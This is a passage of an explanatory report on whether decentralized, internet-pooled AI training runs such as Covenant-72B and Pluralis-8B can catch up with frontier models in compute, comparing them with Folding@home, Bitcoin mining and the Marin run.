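Epoch AI considered computing power the more likely limit. The largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. They had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would need roughly five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. To judge whether they could, Epoch AI looked at two other networks that pool many people's computers:

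- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, similar to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024.
- Bitcoin's mining hardware and infrastructure are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs.

Covenant-72B's training run averaged about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second, based on its batch size and the length of its rounds. That is about 1/35 of Folding@home's peak.

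Alexander Long of Pluralis is more optimistic. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he accepts that volunteers alone can't match large companies but argues that paid participants could surpass them. Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the power needed for the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Long adds that higher costs wouldn't matter much if the larger network produced a better model.

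Bitcoin looks much larger relative to AI in power use than in cost, because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining equipment. Mining chips also can't train language models, so contributors would need different hardware. Single AI sites have grown too, and SpaceX's Colossus 2, at a reported 1.2 gigawatts, has about five times the power of Long's Meta example.

Paying contributors is another difficulty. Bitcoin miners earn a currency they can sell, but a model becomes valuable only if people pay to use it. Long proposes giving contributors a share of the model, which works only if nobody can copy the complete weights. Otherwise, someone could run the model more cheaply in a data centre without paying the people who trained it.

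Pluralis-8B gives some support to the optimistic view. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, but Pluralis admitted only 208 of them and allowed about 60 machines at once. Recruiting enough participants was harder for Covenant-72B, which required much more expensive servers. Its developers had to extend the training schedule because fewer participants joined than planned.

Growth also seems to have slowed in 2026. A 20-fold increase over Consilience would have meant a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by late 2026, but Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience. In July 2026, Sarfi and colleagues still described Covenant-72B as the largest deployment of its kind. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the company's later 13-billion-parameter run as a short test of new software. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, which came out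 in 2025, so the gap to the newest frontier models is probably wider.

A single donation of centralised computing has made a larger training run possible. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift from the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run began in August with a plan to use 11 NVL72 racks for about three months and perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. That is almost six times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Participants in the Covenant-72B run supplied an average of 135 GPUs at a time, fewer than there are in two NVL72 racks.

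In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that had trained Covenant-72B. With Adam, each full replica would need at least 11 servers with eight B200s each. Seventeen replicas, as in the Covenant-72B run, would need about 1,500 GPUs. Each replica's servers would also need fast links between them or a way to split the model over the internet.
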